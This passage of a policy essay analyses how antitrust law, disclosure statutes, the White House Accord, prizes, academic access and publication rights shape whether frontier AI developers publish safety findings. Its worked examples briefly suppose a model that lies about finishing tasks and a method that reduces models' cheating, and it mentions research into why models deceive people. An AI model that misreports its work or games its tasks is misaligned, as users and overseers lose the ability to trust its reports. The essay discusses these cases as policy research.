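Companies often give competition law as a reason for not working together more closely. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

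Felstead thinks companies are unlikely to raise serious problems by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building models for safety tests. The risk is greater if they exchange prices, release dates or product plans. It is also greater if they test each other's unreleased models, because a tester may work out what a rival is about to sell.

Agreements to slow down are much riskier. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them stop publishing related research. A company that pauses alone is legally safe because it makes no agreement, and one that pauses because a law requires it is also safe. But if competitors signed a contract to pause, a court might treat it as an illegal restriction of output. Having an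 independent auditor trigger the pauses would help their defence but not guarantee that it succeeds.

Competition law doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety paper, because a company that decides on its own to publish hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. The law can explain why a company doesn't privately share a dangerous finding with them, but it is a weak reason for keeping a harmless finding secret.

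It is hard to tell how much sharing antitrust law prevents. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers, who think the law is too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. Companies have some reason to worry, since private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages even if the government approves of the arrangement. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the division was monitoring information sharing among AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

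Yet Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that in September 2026 his successor, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that none had asked. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that same week that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Companies seem to need new legal protection more for slowing down together than for sharing safety findings.

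A 1993 law partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks much joint safety testing would qualify, but the law covers only people making or carrying out a contract, so informal help between researchers may not count. It also excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell.

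The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also publish guidance. In 2014 they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and in September 2026 Woodward said the administration was considering an update to cover AI. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include explicit safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity. Restoring the old guidelines wouldn't be enough, because one of their safe harbours was limited to collaborators with no more than 20% of a market, and another required at least three independent research efforts that could substitute for the collaborators' own. The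 leading AI developers would probably fail both tests if they worked together.

A company can ask the Justice Department whether it expects to challenge a specific plan, and the department answers in a business review letter. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department issued these letters quickly to medical suppliers, according to ProMarket. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

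A full exemption would go further. Felstead favours a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. The bill is modelled on a 2015 law that exempts the sharing of information about cyber threats. Congress let that law expire for several weeks in autumn 2025, so an exemption may not last.

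Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that everyone should be deeply suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, since the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

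In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about a special antitrust exemption. Nearly all of them opposed one, but the most common view was that guidance would still be useful. One expert cited a 1978 case in which engineers had banned competitive bidding because, they argued, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court did not allow them to use safety as a defense for the ban.

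The experts are probably right that guidance is enough for sharing safety findings. Guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that courts may find it persuasive. It would lower the legal part of C for private sharing. But it wouldn't make anyone share, so a company could obtain a reassuring letter and still keep its best safety methods to itself.

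### Laws that require disclosure

A disclosure law penalizes companies for not publishing. If P is the expected penalty, a company publishes when B + R + P exceeds L × V + C. The law can also lower C, because a company is less embarrassed by reporting a fault when its competitors have to report theirs.

California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is very similar. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for the most capable.

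| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | What developers can leave out of the public version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of its risk tests | Reports of critical incidents, and summaries of risks from models in internal use | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger security | In force since January 2026 |
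| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours | Trade secrets and security details | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation on request and, for the most capable models, reports of serious incidents | Details of individual datasets that would reveal trade secrets | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

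Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new state laws. An audit could reveal that a developer isn't following the framework it published. How much outsiders learn will depend on how much of the auditor's report becomes public.

SB 53 sensibly requires a developer that redacts information to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, as they can in METR's reports. But the developer decides what counts as a trade secret, and usually nobody outside the company will check. Details of how a company tests its models may well qualify. A bad test result is harder to defend as a trade secret, because a company can't claim that protection just to avoid embarrassment.

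A company could comply with SB 53 and still disclose little of scientific value. Its framework might state that experts test each model for biological risks and that managers review the results, without describing any test in enough detail for others to repeat it. SB 53 also does not require companies to disclose training methods. If it did, its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly persuade a company to reveal a method when doing so would lose it $40 million.

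European officials can demand much more information, including a model's architecture and size, its training methods and the computing power used to train it. These are nearly the same details that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so if they learned of a safety method this way, they couldn't simply pass it on to another developer. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send officials a safety report on each of their most capable models, and publish a summary if that would help reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

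Companies object that disclosure laws can force them to give away valuable information. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets. This objection is weak against SB 53, which mostly asks for summaries and lets companies redact them. A better criticism is that such laws produce paperwork rather than safety. The reply is that officials and employees can hold a company to a public promise. SB 53 helps them do so by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protecting employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

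### The White House Accord and independent audit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from both.

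The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could choose a friendly auditor, agree on an easy set of tests, send the report to its board and publish nothing. The six signatories are also to meet regularly to agree on standards and good practice, which might spread safety methods among them but not beyond.

Audits indirectly affect what a company publishes. Once an outsider knows about a fault, the company has less to gain by hiding it, because the news may come out anyway and the company would then look worse for having hidden it. This effect depends on the auditor being free to speak, as METR largely is at Anthropic.

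Nobody can enforce the Accord, but it may still have some influence on prosecutors. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Justice Department cited it in a memo on how companies should control their AI systems, and warned that firms should be ready to explain their tools to prosecutors. The department also said it wouldn't act as a "general regulator" of AI.

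The government can also ask to see models before the public does. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes a less formal route, in which a developer privately briefs officials on a new ability or early test results. It wants clearer legal protection for companies that do this. Officials learn about a model's abilities through both routes, but neither requires the company to tell anyone how to make a model safer.

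### Prizes, grants and protection from lawsuits

A prize for published safety work increases what a company gains from publishing. Tax relief would do the same if a company received it only after publishing, but the main American tax credit for research does not require publication.

Most existing schemes pay people outside the large developers. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent research, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. These schemes produce more safety research, but the recipients would mostly publish anyway, and the schemes don't change what frontier developers decide to publish.

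To make companies less afraid to publish safety findings, a legislature could stop plaintiffs from using publication as proof of fault. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs. A plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs.

The table shows how both measures would affect three of the invented cases from earlier. The prize is worth $6 million, and the legal protection removes $6 million of expected lawsuit costs in the cases that have them.

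| Finding | B | L × V | C | With neither measure | With the prize | With legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method, after an embargo, that also reveals a weakness | $20m | $10m | $15m, including $6m for lawsuits | Withhold | Publish ($26m against $25m) | Publish ($20m against $19m) |
| A valuable training method, with no embargo | $20m | $60m | 0 | Withhold | Withhold ($26m against $60m) | Withhold |
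| A model that lies about finishing tasks | $2m | 0 | $10m in lost sales | Withhold | Withhold ($8m against $10m) | Withhold |

The prize and legal protection both work when a company's decision about whether to publish is already close. Neither is nearly enough to get the valuable training method published, which would take a prize of more than $40 million. Legal protection also wouldn't persuade a company to disclose that its model lies, because customers who lose confidence in a product can leave without suing. A slightly larger prize would, though the public might reasonably dislike paying a company $9 million for that disclosure.

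Prizes can also waste money on papers that companies would have published without them. If a government gave $6 million each to 100 papers, and 90 of them would have appeared anyway, each extra paper would have cost it $60 million. Companies would also be tempted to relabel product research as safety work, or to submit papers that left out important details. Funders could avoid much of this by paying only after another developer had used the method or an independent evaluator had reproduced the result. They could limit the prizes to subjects that companies neglect, such as the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other.

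The main objection to legal protection is that people harmed by a product would lose evidence. A narrow version could address this by covering only the published paper, so plaintiffs could still obtain and use the company's internal records.

### Computing power and model access for academics

University researchers already want to publish, so another approach is to help them do work that now happens mainly inside companies. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 advanced chips, in 2025. SB 53 created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but California has not yet funded it. The largest company data centres have well over 100,000 chips each, so academics won't train frontier models on any of these public resources.

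Better access for academics leaves B and C roughly unchanged for the companies, but it can shorten L. In an earlier invented example, a rival had an 8% chance each month of learning a method from a recruit, a 4% chance of hearing it in conversation and a 12% chance of discovering it independently, so the secret lasted 4.5 months on average. If published university research raised the chance of independent discovery to 20% and the other two chances stayed the same, the secret would last about 3.4 months on average. The company would then lose less by publishing the method.

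Access to models may be more useful for safety research than computing power. To study why a model deceives people, researchers may need to see its unedited reasoning, train it further or examine its internal workings. An ordinary customer account allows little of this. A company could join an access scheme without providing much useful access, for example by giving researchers free credits for an old model under terms that forbid the most revealing tests.

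People who worry about racing could object that the same computers also support capability research, which universities would publish. Funders can attach conditions to grants, but it is hard to judge which projects are really about safety, as the benchmark results in *Safetywashing* suggest. Still, the risk from a few thousand shared chips is probably small, and researchers can develop many useful tests on modestly sized open-weight models.

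### A right to publish

A manager who judges papers one at a time tends to underestimate how much the company benefits from publishing. Giving researchers a standing right to publish would take many of these decisions away from managers. Recruits could rely on that right, which would increase the benefit to the company, and the researchers who care most about publishing would value the right most.

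When companies pay for university research, their contracts commonly let them delay a paper for a month or more to apply for patents or remove their confidential information, but not block the results altogether. A frontier developer could give its safety staff similar terms. For instance, a researcher could publish if managers hadn't given a specific reason for delay within 60 days. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes about trade secrets or misuse.

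Governments could also guarantee evaluators minimum publication rights in any legally required audit. The terms METR obtained from Anthropic are a possible model. Researchers with no contract need protection too, since a developer can close their accounts for testing its safeguards. In March 2024 several hundred people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who go to officials rather than people who publish papers, so they don't fill this gap.

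Companies can get around rights to publish by labeling a project capability research, assigning it to staff without those rights, or giving evaluators less access. An evaluator who could see the company's list of projects might notice the first two.

The companies' strongest objection is that a researcher might reveal something dangerous or very valuable, and nobody could withdraw it. A delay before publication and an arbitrator would address most of this objection, but they wouldn't satisfy MIRI, which feared that people might need years to recognise that an idea was dangerous.

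### Free licences for safety patents

A royalty-free licence lets anyone use a patented method without paying. It reduces R to zero for that method, so on its own it makes publication slightly less attractive. The loss is tiny because R was already close to zero for training methods. Other developers benefit because they can adopt a published safety method without fear of a lawsuit.

The famous precedent is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let other carmakers use freely. But a rival could see how the belt worked by looking at one, which isn't true of most methods for training a model.

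A later scheme, the Eco-Patent Commons, had less success. Several large companies set it up in 2008 to offer free use of patents on environmental technology. Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers examined 238 of these patents in *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology* (2013) and found no sign that making them free had helped the inventions spread. This may be because companies mostly gave up patents they had little use for.

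A safety licence could fail if the developer kept secret the details that make the patented method work, or if it copied OpenAI's patent pledge and excluded anyone whose activities harm the company. A useful licence would come with working code, be irrevocable, bind any later owner of the patent, and lapse only for someone who sued over the same technology. That exception would preserve most of the developer's protection against lawsuits, which developers might otherwise object to giving up.

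### Which measures reach safety methods

Another developer can use a safety method to improve its own models, while a safety report mostly helps outsiders judge the company that wrote it.

| Measure | Main effect on the publication rule | Safety methods or reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing through the Forum | Lowers C | Mostly warnings, perhaps some methods, for members only |
| Guidance on competition law | Lowers the legal part of C for private sharing | Either, if companies choose to share |
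| American state disclosure laws | Add a penalty for silence and lower C | Reports |
| EU rules | Add a penalty for silence | Reports for the public, some methods for officials |
| White House Accord | Makes concealment riskier if auditors can speak | Reports, mainly for the board |
| Prizes and tax relief | Raise B | Methods, if funders require proof that they work |
| Protection from lawsuits | Lowers C | Mostly findings about faults |
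| Academic access | Shortens L | Methods, from universities |
| A right to publish | Raises B | Both |
| Free patent licences | Reduce R to zero | Methods that are already public |

Legally binding measures mostly produce reports. A legislature can require every developer to issue a safety framework because it knows what one should contain. It can't easily require a company to publish a particular safety method, because officials don't know the method exists until somebody tells them. A general duty to publish every useful safety method would also reduce the reward for finding one, and companies would dispute which methods it covered.

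Most of the measures that could get companies to publish methods depend on the company's consent, and they work best when the method has little commercial value. They are still hard to apply to a method like the one that reduces cheating, which makes models both safer and easier to sell. An embargo could reduce the company's loss from publishing such a method enough for a prize to make a difference. But someone would have to know about the method to ask for it, and an auditor with access to the company's finished safety projects would be the most likely person to find it.
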